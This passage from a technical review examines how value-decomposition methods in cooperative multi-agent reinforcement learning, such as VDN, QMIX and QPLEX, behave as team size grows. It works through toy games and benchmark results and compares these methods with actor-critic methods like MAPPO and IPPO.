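The training data also matter on SMAC. Wang and colleagues recorded everything a VDN team experienced during training on nine maps, then trained new teams on the recordings alone. QPLEX and QTRAN learned well from them, but VDN did poorly. In separate tests on recordings from QMIX, QMIX was not always stable. These tests compare methods and do not isolate the effect of team size. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the behaviour of non-linear mixing networks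 on fixed data as largely unexplored.

### How one team error reaches every agent

The gradient passes the team's single error to each agent's utility, multiplied by that utility's slope in the mixing function.

In the toy example that introduced VDN and QMIX, VDN values (attack, wait) at 7 when the payoff is −12. With a learning rate of 0.01, the error of −19 lowers hunter 1's utility for attacking from 4 to 3.62 and hunter 2's utility for waiting from 3 to 2.62. Both utilities fall by the same amount, although the team could earn 10 if hunter 2 alone acted differently.

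QMIX can give agents different shares of an error, but the shares depend on the mixing network's current values. In the toy QMIX, the slope is 1 at (attack, wait) and 0.018 at (retreat, retreat), so the same error would move the utilities about 1/55 as far at (retreat, retreat). The slopes are never negative, so an error cannot raise one agent's utility while lowering another's.

A method can assign agents different credit only by comparing many joint actions. Suppose each agent picks A or B at random and every A adds 1 to the team's reward. An agent could compare the team's average reward when it picks A with the average when it picks B, but its teammates' choices would add noise. For the true difference of 1 to be three times its standard error, the agent would need about 9 samples in a team of two and 234 in a team of 27.

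VDN needs fewer samples here because it fits all the utilities together and so accounts for the teammates' actions. If the reward has no other noise, 28 suitably varied joint actions are enough to work out the effects of all 27 agents. This advantage shrinks when the reward depends on combinations of actions that a sum cannot represent, because the unexplained part acts as noise.

In this example, the data needed grow roughly linearly with team size under either approach, but the calculation covers only one simple reward. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) argues from earlier work that shared rewards are hard to scale to many agents, and uses local rewards instead. The method VAST addresses the same problem by assigning values to sub-teams.

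### Mixing on information the agents lack

QMIX's mixing network uses the true state, but an agent that observes the same thing in two states has the same utilities in both. *PAC* (2022) points out that the agent must then rank its actions the same way in both states, which further restricts Q_tot and can cause large errors.

The best joint action for a known state can be a poor choice for agents who cannot tell which state they are in. However, Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024) prove in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that using the state to mix the agents' utilities adds no bias to how QMIX and QPLEX select actions. Because the utilities do not depend on the state, the greedy joint action is the same in every state that fits the agents' histories, so it also maximises the average of Q_tot over those states. The argument does not apply to Weighted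 QMIX, whose original analysis assumes that every agent sees the full state.

Conditioning the mixing on the state can still change which utilities the agents learn. Suppose the prey is equally likely to be on the left or the right, hunter 1 cannot tell which, and hunter 2's action has no effect.

| Hunter 1's action | Prey on the left | Prey on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search left | 10 | −15 | −2.5 |
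| Search right | −15 | 10 | −2.5 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is best for hunter 1. If the mixing network ignores the state, QMIX fits the average rewards and hunter 1 waits. If the network uses the state, the idealised QMIX can fit a separate monotonic function for each side, but both functions must rank hunter 1's actions in the same order. Ranking left first, then waiting, then right gives an exact fit to the rewards when the prey is on the left, but assigns all three actions the same value when it is on the right. With uniformly random data, this ranking has a total squared error of 316.7, compared with 362.5 for the best fit that ranks waiting first. Hunter 1 therefore searches left (or right, by symmetry) and loses 2.5 on average. The same ranking still has the lowest error if the data come from a hunter who waits and explores with ε = 0.1.

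Marchesini and colleagues also tested how much the state helps in practice by replacing it with random numbers or zeros. They used a battle with 15 allied units in SMACLite, a lightweight version of SMAC, and separately tuned the versions without the state.

| Input to the mixing network | QMIX, average return | QPLEX, average return |
|---|---|---|
| True state | 15.8 | 16.2 |
| Random numbers | 14.5 | 18.0 |
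| Zeros | 14.7 | 18.3 |

QMIX did slightly better with the state, and QPLEX did better without it, although its results with the state varied considerably between runs.

Marchesini and colleagues do not prove or measure an effect of team size. A larger team might suffer more if each agent observes a smaller share of the state, but that share depends on how far the agents can see as well as how many there are.

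## Experiments that vary the number of agents

A team's reward can fall as agents join because the learned values get worse or because the task gets harder for every method. To help tell these causes apart, some experiments use small games whose best joint action is known, and others train several methods on the same task at each team size.

### Six agents and a known answer

Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2021), in *Analysing factorizations of action-value networks for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained small networks on one-shot games. Each run drew 100,000 joint actions uniformly at random, so no method had to explore, and each result is an average over ten runs. VDN adds up one value per agent. Other versions add up one value for every pair of agents or every group of three, and a joint learner has a separate network output for each joint action. QMIX and QPLEX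 were not among the methods. With six agents, the games work as follows:

- Dispersion: the agents choose between two actions and earn the size of the smaller group.
- Platonia dilemma: they earn 6 if exactly one of them sends a telegram, and 0 otherwise.
- Climb: they earn 6 if all play A, 3 if nobody does, and 0 otherwise.
- Penalty: they earn 6 if all play A or all play C, and 3 if all play B. They lose 6 if they mix A and C with no B among them. Everything else pays 0.
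- Aloha: six islands in a two-by-three grid decide whether to broadcast. A broadcast earns 2 if no neighbouring island broadcasts, and costs 1 otherwise.

*The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, lists the results for every method. Each cell below gives the mean squared error, then the reward the team loses by playing the method's top-ranked joint action.

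| Game (best reward) | VDN | Pairs | Triples | Joint learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion (3) | 0.62; 1.7 | 0.09; 0 | 0.09; 0 | 0.00; 0 |
| Platonia (6) | 2.22; 6 | 1.69; 6 | 1.69; 6 | 0.00; 0 |
| Climb (6) | 0.58; 3 | 0.25; 0 | 0.17; 3 | 0.17; 2.7 |
| Penalty (6) | 2.18; 3 | 1.29; 6 | 0.54; 3 | 1.60; 0.9 |
| Aloha (6) | 4.78; 6 | 0.91; 0 | 0.07; 0 | 1.13; 0 |

VDN fell short of the best reward in all five games and earned nothing in the Platonia dilemma. In that game, an agent that sends a telegram earns 6 only if the other five stay silent, which happens once in 32 tries when they act randomly. An agent that stays silent earns 6 if exactly one of the others sends, which happens five times in 32. Silence has the higher average reward, so every agent stays silent. Learning values for pairs or triples of agents led to the same choice. Only groups of five solved the dilemma, but they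 did not find the best joint action in the penalty game.

A lower error did not always lead to a better choice. In the penalty game, pairs had a lower error than VDN but earned 0, while VDN earned 3 by choosing B for every agent.

The sum over pairs did solve the climb game, but its success didn't depend on the game's best reward. With identical agents, a sum over pairs makes the team's value a quadratic function of the number of agents playing A. The payoff is 3 when nobody plays A and 0 when one to five agents do, so the closest quadratic falls and then rises, reaching its highest value, 3.2, when all six play A. If all-A paid nothing, the closest quadratic would still rank it first, at 2.6 against 2.0 for nobody playing A. A sum over triples gives a cubic function, which fits the zeros better and gives all-A a negative value.

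VDN did much better in a sixth game, where agents interact only with their neighbours. Six firefighters protect seven houses, and each firefighter can reach two houses. The game has 779 best joint actions if we count each pattern of fires separately. VDN identified 700 of them, the joint learner identified 656, and pairs identified all 779.

### The same games with nine and twelve agents

Castellini and colleagues enlarged three of the games. Each cell in the dispersion game table gives the mean squared error, then how many of the best joint actions the method identified.

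| Agents | Joint actions | Best joint actions | VDN | Pairs | Joint learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 20 | 0.62; 5 | 0.09; 20 | 0.00; 20 |
| 9 | 512 | 252 | 0.74; 124 | 0.06; 252 | 0.93; 162 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 924 | 1.17; 186 | 0.17; 924 | 19.48; 210 |

VDN's error nearly doubles from six agents to twelve, but its fit is no worse. The game treats the two actions alike, so both have the same average reward, and the sum of per-agent values closest to the payoffs is a constant. That constant's error is the variance of the payoffs, which is 0.62, 0.74 and 1.17 at the three team sizes and exactly matches the measured error. VDN learns nothing useful about this game at any size. A random ranking would identify about 6, 124 and 208 of the best joint actions, which is close to what VDN found.

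The joint learner does get worse with more agents, because it is trained on each joint action about 1,560 times with six agents but only 24 times with twelve. A network that always output 0 would have an error of 22.8 in the twelve-agent game, so the joint learner, with an error of 19.48, has barely started to learn. Pairwise networks avoid this problem because each of the 66 networks has only four outputs. However, they don't let the agents find the best joint action by choosing separately, so the team needs a central search or an exchange of messages.

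The uniform data make VDN look worse on this game than it would in ordinary training. Castellini and colleagues repeated the six-agent version with a softmax policy, got similar results, and concluded that a method that fails on uniform data is unlikely to do better on other data. But at the temperature they used, VDN's nearly equal utilities keep its choices close to random, so its data stay nearly uniform. A greedier team that had split three and three would mostly repeat that choice. Any agent that switched would then cut the reward from 3 to 2, so VDN's next update would preserve the split.

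In Aloha, VDN fails even with two islands. The pair earns 2 if one island broadcasts, 0 if neither does and −2 if both do. Against a neighbour that acts at random, broadcasting averages 0 and silence averages 1, so the sum of per-island values that best fits the team reward favours silence for both islands. It also favours silence for every island on the larger grids, where the team earns 0 instead of the possible 6 with six islands, 10 with nine and 12 with twelve. From six to twelve islands, the squared error of this sum rises from 4.8 to about 7.2, more slowly than the number of islands. No island has more than four neighbours on any grid, so extra islands repeat the same conflict without making it worse. A sum of pairwise values found every best joint action at all three sizes.

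The firefighting game with nine agents has more than half a million combinations of fires and actions. Factors over pairs of agents fitted the values of all of them exactly, because at most two agents can reach any house. The joint learner identified only 2,556 of the 17,682 best joint actions.

Castellini and colleagues did not add agents to the climb and penalty games, the two that involve relative overgeneralisation, but VDN's averages for the climb game can be calculated for larger teams. With two agents, playing A and avoiding A earn the same on average. With six agents, avoiding A earns 16 times as much as playing it, and with twelve, 1,024 times as much. The gap grows because all the agents have to choose A together, as in the A-or-B game described earlier.

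### Games that punish every mismatch

Tao and colleagues' risk-reward games are random payoff games that also require all agents to agree. Each agent's actions have hidden labels and random individual rewards. If all the agents pick actions with the same label, the team earns the sum of their individual rewards. If even one label differs, the team loses that sum. They generated five games at each of three sizes.

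| Agents | Actions each | Joint actions with a positive reward | Joint actions at most one agent's change away from a positive reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 4% | 52% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.16% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 8 | 0.024% | 0.9% |

With three agents, QMIX settled on roughly the smallest positive reward, while QTRAN and Weighted QMIX reached moderate ones. With five agents, these methods rarely earned a positive reward. MRVF, Tao and colleagues' own method, always found the best joint action with three agents and usually found it with five agents and five actions. With eight actions, it did better than the others but often missed the best joint action, which Tao and colleagues attribute to the sparse rewards.

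VDN's averages suggest why QMIX would end up with the smallest positive reward. Most joint actions are mismatches, and in a mismatch a larger individual reward increases the team's loss. With three agents and uniformly random data, an agent's utility for an action is −0.92 times its individual reward for that action, plus 0.08 times its teammates' rewards for the matching actions, plus a constant. Each agent therefore prefers actions with small individual rewards. With five agents and five actions, the weight on teammates' rewards drops to 0.0032, so the benefit of matching has almost no effect on how an agent ranks its actions.

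Because every agent has to match, adding agents also makes positive rewards much rarer. The table also shows that a three-agent team that has settled on a mismatch is often one agent's exploratory action away from a positive reward, while a five-agent team almost never is. MRVF's results show that the best reward was still reachable with five agents and five actions, but its agents see the team's earlier choices and use a central network while they act, so its results are not directly comparable with QMIX's.

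### Larger teams and larger mixing networks

Phan, Ritz and colleagues (2021) tested their method, VAST, on teams of up to 800 agents. They suspected that a mixing network becomes a bottleneck when it needs one input per agent. VAST divides the agents into sub-teams, adds up the utilities within each one, and feeds only these totals into the mixing function. With 80 agents in 20 sub-teams, the function has 20 inputs instead of 80. IGM still holds for the agents as long as it holds for the sub-team totals. A learned policy can reassign agents to sub-teams at every step.

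Each method ran 30 times on three tasks. In Warehouse, robots carry items from work stations to drop-off points and lose reward for collisions. In Battle, the team fights an army of the same size that moves at random and attacks any agent it sees. In GaussianSqueeze, each agent picks a number from 0 to 9 once, and the reward is highest when the total is a little above 400. The baselines were QMIX, QTRAN and independent learners.

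| Task | Smaller team | Larger team |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 4 agents: QTRAN learned slightly faster than VAST | 16 agents: VAST was well ahead and all the baselines did poorly |
| Battle | 20 agents: VAST was slightly ahead | 80 agents: VAST was well ahead |
| GaussianSqueeze | 200 agents: VAST, QMIX and QTRAN did equally well | 800 agents: VAST was well ahead |

Phan and colleagues did not test QPLEX or MAPPO. They used each method's utilities as critics for separately learned policies, because methods that act directly on their utilities are very sensitive to the exploration schedule. The results therefore show how well the utilities guide an actor, which may differ from how well QMIX performs when agents take their highest-utility actions.

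In these comparisons, VAST combined the sub-team totals with QTRAN's mixing function. It outperformed QTRAN itself, but probably not because it could represent more functions, since for any fixed assignment a function of sub-team totals is also a function of the individual utilities. The advantage suggests that a mixing function with many inputs is hard to train. The comparison with QMIX is less clear because QTRAN's mixing function avoids the monotonicity constraint, so VAST may have fitted payoffs that QMIX cannot represent. Even random assignment to sub-teams beat the best baseline in Warehouse with 16 agents and GaussianSqueeze with 800, so the sub-teams did not have to be meaningful there. In Battle with 80 agents, random assignment only matched the best baseline. The learned assignment did better, although it used only a few of the 20 available sub-teams.

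When VAST adds up the sub-team totals, the result is a plain sum over all the agents, which is VDN. Phan and colleagues ran this version only on the smaller teams, where it learned steadily. Their results therefore don't show whether VDN would also have beaten QMIX with 16, 80 or 800 agents.

QMIX did worse than VDN with 16 agents in *PairVDN* (2025), which tests a method that assigns values to pairs of agents. On a task called Box Jump, all the methods did about equally well with eight agents, but with 16 agents, QMIX became unstable and independent Q-learning stopped working. After training, the 16-agent QMIX team earned 1.033 in all four test settings, with no variation across 20 episodes, while VDN earned between 1.22 and 1.26. QMIX can represent any sum of agent values that VDN can, so its lower reward must come from training.

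The GaussianSqueeze result is harder to interpret because the target stayed at 400 while the team grew. To earn the maximum reward of about 423, agents need to average about 2.2 each in a team of 200 but about 0.6 each in a team of 800. Random play by 200 agents gives a total of about 900 and a reward of about 1.7. With 800 agents, the total is about 3,600 and the reward is too small to store as a 32-bit number, so every method has to drift towards small numbers before the reward can guide it. VAST may be better at reaching that point or at learning once the reward appears, and the experiment does not separate the two.

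### Tasks that change with the team

Several newer experiments use between 2 and 20 agents. *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025) reports that QMIX's return fell from 3.25 with two robots to 2.10 with four and 1.45 with six, although training grew from 20 million to 40 million steps. It links this 55% drop to the growth in joint actions from 25 to 15,625. But the warehouse grew with the team, from tiny to small to medium, and longer trips alone could lower the return. The two-robot test also used a different version of the environment. The scaling test covered only QMIX, so it does not show whether other methods would have declined less.

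*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation* (2026) compares several methods on a radio network for vehicles with 4, 8 and 16 agents. In the tests with rapidly changing signal strength, value decomposition earned less than independent Q-learning with 4 and 8 agents but more with 16. All the methods earned somewhat less in larger networks, so value decomposition improved only relative to independent learning. The advantage of actor-critic methods over value-based ones also grew with the number of agents.

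In the SMACv2 tests by Baisero and colleagues described earlier, QPLEX's difficulties did not grow with team size.

Larger teams can also need more memory and computation. *Distributed Area Coverage with High Altitude Balloons Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes QMIX as hard to scale beyond five to seven balloons, and names the replay buffer and the networks as practical constraints. The paper gives this as a limitation of its design and does not measure a size at which training fails. Each balloon observes five numbers about every other balloon, so a team of seven stores 210 such numbers per step, and a team of 20 would store 1,900. The same growth would occur with any method that uses these observations. QMIX also has to be retrained from scratch for each team size.

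Tao and colleagues ran out of GPU memory when they ran MRVF on the SMAC battle with 24 allied units, so they replaced one of the network's inputs with a simpler one. MRVF needs more computation than QMIX because it fits its values several times per step, so this limit does not carry over to QMIX.

### Harder tasks and less accurate values

If the task also changes when the team grows, a lower reward is weak evidence about a method's accuracy. But if another method does well at the same team size, the larger task is still learnable, and at least part of the drop in reward is due to the method that did worse.

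| Task | Agents | What else changed | Method that did better than VDN or QMIX in the largest team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion, Aloha | 6 to 12 | Size of the rewards | Pairs |
| Random payoff games | 3 to 5 | Positive rewards became much rarer | MRVF, with communication |
| Warehouse (Phan and colleagues) | 4 to 16 | More possible collisions | VAST |
| Battle | 20 to 80 | The enemy army grew equally | VAST |
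| GaussianSqueeze | 200 to 800 | Random play moved further from the target | VAST |
| Box Jump | 8 to 16 | More agents to coordinate | VDN, ahead of QMIX |
| *MARL Warehouse Robots* | 2 to 6 | Map, environment version and training time | Not compared |

The clearest evidence that larger teams make training harder comes from Warehouse, Battle and Box Jump. In Warehouse and Battle, QTRAN performed about as well as VAST with the smaller team but much worse with the larger one, even though VAST used the same mixing function on fewer inputs. In Box Jump, QMIX performed about as well as VDN with eight agents but worse with 16, even though QMIX can represent every sum that VDN can. QMIX also performed much worse than VAST with the larger Warehouse and Battle teams, but VAST did not have the monotonicity constraint there, so training difficulty and QMIX's limited representation could both have contributed.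 None of these results shows that the constraint itself does more harm as teams grow.

The dispersion game and Aloha test a limit on representation only for VDN, which fails at the smallest team size as well as the largest. The random payoff games come closest to testing whether non-monotonic payoffs do more harm in larger teams. QMIX's results got worse from three to five agents, but the share of joint actions with a positive reward also fell 25-fold. To separate the effects of non-monotonic payoffs and rarer rewards, an experiment could add agents to a non-monotonic task while keeping fixed the number who must act together, and train QMIX and QPLEX on it. Aloha has that structure, but Castellini and colleagues ran neither method on it.

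## Comparisons with actor-critic methods

Actor-critic methods also give each agent its own policy, but they don't have to satisfy the IGM constraint. If that constraint is what limits QMIX and QPLEX, actor-critic methods should do better wherever it matters. Their lead should also grow with team size if the constraint does more harm in larger teams.

### The permutation game

*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) makes the case with a simple two-agent game. Each agent chooses action 1 or 2. The team earns 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they match, so (1, 2) and (2, 1) are equally good.

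Fu and colleagues prove that no joint value satisfying IGM can equal these payoffs. If agent 1 had a higher utility for action 1, IGM would rule out (2, 1) as a best pair, although it pays as much as (1, 2). Any other strict preference by either agent would rule out one of the two winning pairs in the same way. If neither agent preferred either action, all four pairs would be greedy and must have the same value, although two of them pay 0.

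The proof relies on the strict form of IGM, in which the agents' separate choices must produce every best joint action. The looser form that Tao and colleagues use allows the exact payoffs, because agent 1 can prefer action 1 and agent 2 action 2, which makes their greedy pair one of the two best.

The team needs only one winning pair. As in the earlier game that rewards two agents for matching, the idealised QMIX still picks a winning pair, and QPLEX's values can come arbitrarily close to the payoffs. Only VDN fails to distinguish winning pairs from losing ones when trained on uniformly random data, because its best fit assigns 0.5 to all four pairs. Fu and colleagues fitted all three methods to the payoffs and none reached zero error, but that does not show that the agents chose badly.

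QPLEX can still fail during training. If both agents start out preferring action 1, they earn 0. The closest fit that keeps this preference assigns a value of 2/3 to (1, 1) and to each winning pair, and gradient descent can stop there if the gradient passes through QPLEX's weights. If the implementation blocks that gradient, the errors push both agents equally hard towards action 2, and if both switch they earn 0 again.

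A policy gradient method adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Let p be the probability that agent 1 plays action 1, and q the probability that agent 2 does. The expected reward is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

The slope of the expected return with respect to p, the probability that agent 1 plays action 1, is 1 − 2q, where q is the same probability for agent 2. Agent 1 should therefore play action 1 more often whenever agent 2 plays it less than half the time. Suppose p is 0.6 and q is 0.5. The slope for agent 2 is −0.2, so q falls. The slope for agent 1 then becomes positive, so p rises, and the probabilities move apart until the team always plays (1, 2). Training could stall only at the saddle point where both probabilities equal 0.5, and random noise in the updates helps the agents leave it. Fu and colleagues use this argument to prove that policy gradient learning can reach an optimum.

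The agents must be able to learn different policies, because if they share one, p equals q and the expected reward is at most 0.5. Each agent therefore needs its own network or a shared network that takes the agent's identity as an input. The same holds for value decomposition, since identical networks with identical inputs produce identical utilities.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Why do policy gradient methods work so well in cooperative MARL?*, describe the game for N agents with N actions each, who earn 1 only if all their actions differ. Half of the joint actions earn this reward with two agents, 9.4% with four and 0.24% with eight. The proof that separate policies learn a winning joint action covers only the two-agent game, where either agent can turn a losing pair into a winning one by switching alone. If three agents all play action 1, at least two of them have to switch, so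 once their policies always choose that action, the policy gradient is zero for every agent. With four agents, separate policies still reached one of the 24 winning joint actions in experiments.

Fu and colleagues also tested a multi-step version called Bridge. Two agents start at opposite ends of a bridge too narrow for both, and each must reach the other's starting point, so one has to step aside and wait. Policy gradient agents with separate networks or identity inputs reached the best possible score of −0.48 in all three runs. With the same batch size, a shared policy without identities scored −0.64, QMIX −1.18 and QPLEX −1.48. These results fit the explanation from the permutation game, but they don't isolate the effect of IGM, because the methods also explore differently and learn from different data.

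### Why a critic need not satisfy IGM

IGM does not restrict the critics in MAPPO and IPPO because they take no actions as input. The critics in COMA and MADDPG take the joint action as input, but they can also be arbitrary functions because training never searches all the joint actions for the best one.

After each batch of experience, MAPPO and IPPO compute an advantage for every action taken, which measures how much better things went than the critic predicted. It sums the prediction errors δ from that step onwards, giving later errors less weight. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the single-agent method behind both, multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and usually stops rewarding changes once this ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2. If a hunter attacked with probability 0.10 and the attack went well, the objective gives no incentive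 to raise that probability above 0.12 until new experience comes in.

A poor critic makes the policy updates noisy or biased, but it does not force an agent to rank its actions in the same order whatever its teammates do. The policies are still limited because each agent acts without seeing the others' choices, so the team cannot switch at random between the joint actions (1, 2) and (2, 1). Fu and colleagues remove this limit by letting agents choose in turn and see the earlier choices, but the agents must then communicate while they act.

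### Policy gradients also average over teammates

A policy gradient makes an action more likely if its average return against the teammates' current behaviour is higher than the agent's overall average. VDN ranks actions by the same average return per action. If both hunters in the earlier example act at random, attacking earns −4.67 on average, compared with −4.11 across all actions, so the probability of attacking falls. Attacking becomes the best choice only once the other hunter attacks more than about 36% of the time, assuming he splits the rest evenly between waiting and retreating.

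In the A-or-B game the correspondence is exact, because an agent gains by moving probability from B to A under the same condition that makes VDN rank A first. With the earlier payoffs (10 if everyone plays A, otherwise −1 for each agent that plays A) and agents that start by choosing at random, an exact policy gradient leads four agents to all-A but five agents to all-B, which earns 0. The idealised QMIX, trained on uniformly random data, still found all-A with seven agents. Even a perfect critic would not help, because it would only give a more accurate estimate of each agent's average return over its teammates' actions. Relative overgeneralisation can therefore lead actor-critic methods to suboptimal joint policies too, and it gets worse for them with every agent whose cooperation the reward requires.

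The experiments agree. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* includes this payoff table, the penalty game, which two agents play for 25 steps:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | k | 0 | 10 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays C | 10 | 0 | k |

The best return is 250, and playing (B, B) throughout earns 50. With k = 0, all nine methods came within 0.02 of 250. With k at −25, −50, −75 or −100, all of them, including MAPPO, IPPO, VDN and QMIX, ended at about 50. This is expected, because with a random teammate A earns (k + 10)/3 on average and B earns 2/3, so A looks worse once k is below −8. The on-policy actor-critic methods trained for ten times as many steps as the value-decomposition methods but did no better.

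The best possible return in the climbing game is 275. MAPPO and IPPO earned 175 in every run, which is the return for always playing the pair of actions that pays 7. VDN and QMIX also averaged 175, but their returns varied between runs.

Tao and colleagues ran MAPPO on the task in which eight predators are penalized for attacking a prey alone. They report that when the payoffs are highly non-monotonic, MAPPO performs poorly, and so do the value-decomposition methods that were not designed for such payoffs. They attribute MAPPO's failure to suboptimal Nash equilibria, citing the theory by Ye and colleagues, but did not test this explanation separately. Reducing ε more slowly, which had helped QMIX on this task before, worked again at a penalty of 2 but not at 5.

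### IPPO on StarCraft, 2020

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested IPPO on 16 SMAC maps against the game's hardest scripted opponent. Despite the known theoretical shortcomings of independent learning, IPPO beat QMIX on three difficult maps with six to eight allied units. Its median win rates after 10 million steps were 80% on corridor, 60% on 6h_vs_8z and 90% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

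In an ablation, IPPO without policy clipping did poorly on all six maps tested, and a lower learning rate did not make up for the loss. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that clipping keeps each agent's surroundings from changing too fast as its teammates learn. This explains IPPO's lead over a simpler independent actor-critic method, but not its lead over QMIX, since no experiment changed only the IGM constraint.

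They also showed that IPPO is prone to relative overgeneralisation on a hunting task with a penalty of 2, and concluded that SMAC does not seem to pose this problem. They suggest this may be because a team in battle can break a difficult simultaneous choice into a sequence of easier ones. If so, QMIX's poorer results on SMAC are weak evidence that it struggles with non-monotonic payoffs. The tuning was also uneven, since they adjusted IPPO's network, batch size and number of updates separately for individual maps and describe no similar effort for QMIX.

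### Nine methods on 25 tasks, 2021

*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* tuned every method by grid search on one task from each environment, then ran each with five random seeds. It includes VDN and QMIX but not QPLEX. On-policy methods trained for 20 or 40 million steps and off-policy methods for 2 or 4 million. The paper gave on-policy methods more steps because they cannot reuse old experience but are not generally slower in a fast simulator.

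Value decomposition did well when rewards were frequent. In Tag, a pursuit task with two or three agents, QMIX scored 31.2 and MAPPO 18.5. On the SMAC map MMM2, which has ten allied units, VDN and QMIX each scored about 18.4 and MAPPO 17.8.

The large losses came in two environments with sparse rewards. In Level-Based Foraging, agents search a grid for food and can collect an item only if the levels of the agents loading it add up to the item's level. In the Multi-Robot Warehouse, robots earn a reward only for delivering a requested shelf.

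| Task | Agents | Independent Q-learning | VDN | QMIX | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 10×10 grid, 3 items | 3 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Foraging, 15×15 grid, 5 items | 3 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Foraging, 15×15 grid, 5 items | 4 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Warehouse, tiny | 2 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 20.22 | 21.16 |
| Warehouse, tiny | 4 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 31.82 | 49.42 |
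| Warehouse, small | 4 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 19.78 | 27.00 |

"Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks" suggests that value decomposition needs fairly dense rewards to learn how to split the team's value. But independent Q-learning, which has no joint value to split, failed on the same tasks. This points to something it shares with VDN and QMIX, such as ε-greedy exploration, a replay buffer filled with old behaviour, or fewer training steps than the on-policy methods. The actor-critic methods COMA and MADDPG also learned almost nothing in the warehouse tasks.

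Team size is not the cause either. QMIX already failed with two robots. In foraging, its score collapsed when the grid and the number of items grew but the team stayed at three agents, and it recovered slightly when a fourth agent joined on the larger grid.

### MAPPO with equal budgets, 2021

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) made the fairest of these comparisons between MAPPO and QMIX in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*. They tuned both methods with grid searches of equal size. On SMAC, they trained both for up to 10 million steps, with six seeds on each of 23 maps. The table shows median win rates on some of these maps.

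| SMAC map | Allied units | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 | 100% | 98.4% | 92.2% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 | 89.1% | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 | 88.3% | 84.4% | 9.4% |
| corridor | 6 | 100% | 98.4% | 84.4% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8 | 84.4% | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| MMM2 | 10 | 90.6% | 86.7% | 87.5% |
| bane_vs_bane | 24 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25m | 25 | 100% | 100% | 85.9% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | 93.8% | 69.5% | 39.1% |

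QMIX did not beat this version of MAPPO on any map, but it came within five points on most. Yu and colleagues also report that MAPPO and IPPO matched or exceeded QPLEX and Weighted QMIX. Their ablations cover five PPO implementation choices, which explain MAPPO's success but not why QMIX lost.

In three small particle tasks with two or three agents, MAPPO and QMIX performed about equally. The largest gap was in Google Research Football, where MAPPO scored in 66% to 95% of attempts across six scenarios and QMIX scored in 3% to 16%.

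The football experiments also partly test why QMIX did poorly. CDS, a value-decomposition method that adds a reward for agents behaving differently from one another, reached 58% to 94% in five of the scenarios but only 4% in the sixth. A method can therefore keep IGM and still recover most of the performance QMIX lost, so poor exploration probably explains more of that loss than IGM does.

Fu and colleagues later ran CDS with QMIX's mixing network and with QPLEX's. Switching from QMIX's to QPLEX's changed the median win rate by ten points or less in five scenarios and raised it from 2% to 21% in the sixth, a corner kick. Being able to represent non-monotonic values made little difference in most of these tasks. Their policy gradient methods beat both versions of CDS in four scenarios. In a fifth, their method with separate networks led by only four points. In a simple two-player passing drill,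 their best policy gradient method reached 53%, while CDS with QPLEX reached 87%. MAPPO had reached 95% on the same drill in the experiments by Yu and colleagues, so an actor-critic method's score can also vary widely between studies.

Giving each agent its own network works in the permutation game but can hurt performance in larger teams. On MMM2, agents with separate networks won 13% of battles, while agents that shared a network with identity inputs won 91%. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the model.

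### QMIX and QPLEX together, 2025

Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) compared eleven methods, including QMIX and QPLEX, in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They concluded that value-decomposition methods tend to converge to suboptimal policies as the number of agents grows, and do much worse than actor-critic methods. Within each task, every method was run for the same number of steps, with five seeds. The number of steps ranged from 5 million to 100 million across tasks.

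The table includes MAA2C, which resembles MAPPO but does not clip its updates and uses each batch only once. Higher scores are better throughout. In Spread, agents must cover landmarks without colliding. In Pressure Plate, agents must stand on plates to open doors for the others, so that the last one can reach a treasure chest. The warehouse tasks are harder versions of those in the 2021 benchmark.

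| Task | Agents | QMIX | QPLEX | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 12×12 grid | 2 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Foraging, 8×8 grid | 3 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Foraging, 9×9 grid | 3 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Foraging, 20×20 grid | 5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Foraging, 30×30 grid | 7 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Foraging, 25×25 grid | 8 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
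| Warehouse, tiny | 2 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 2.25 | 2.91 |
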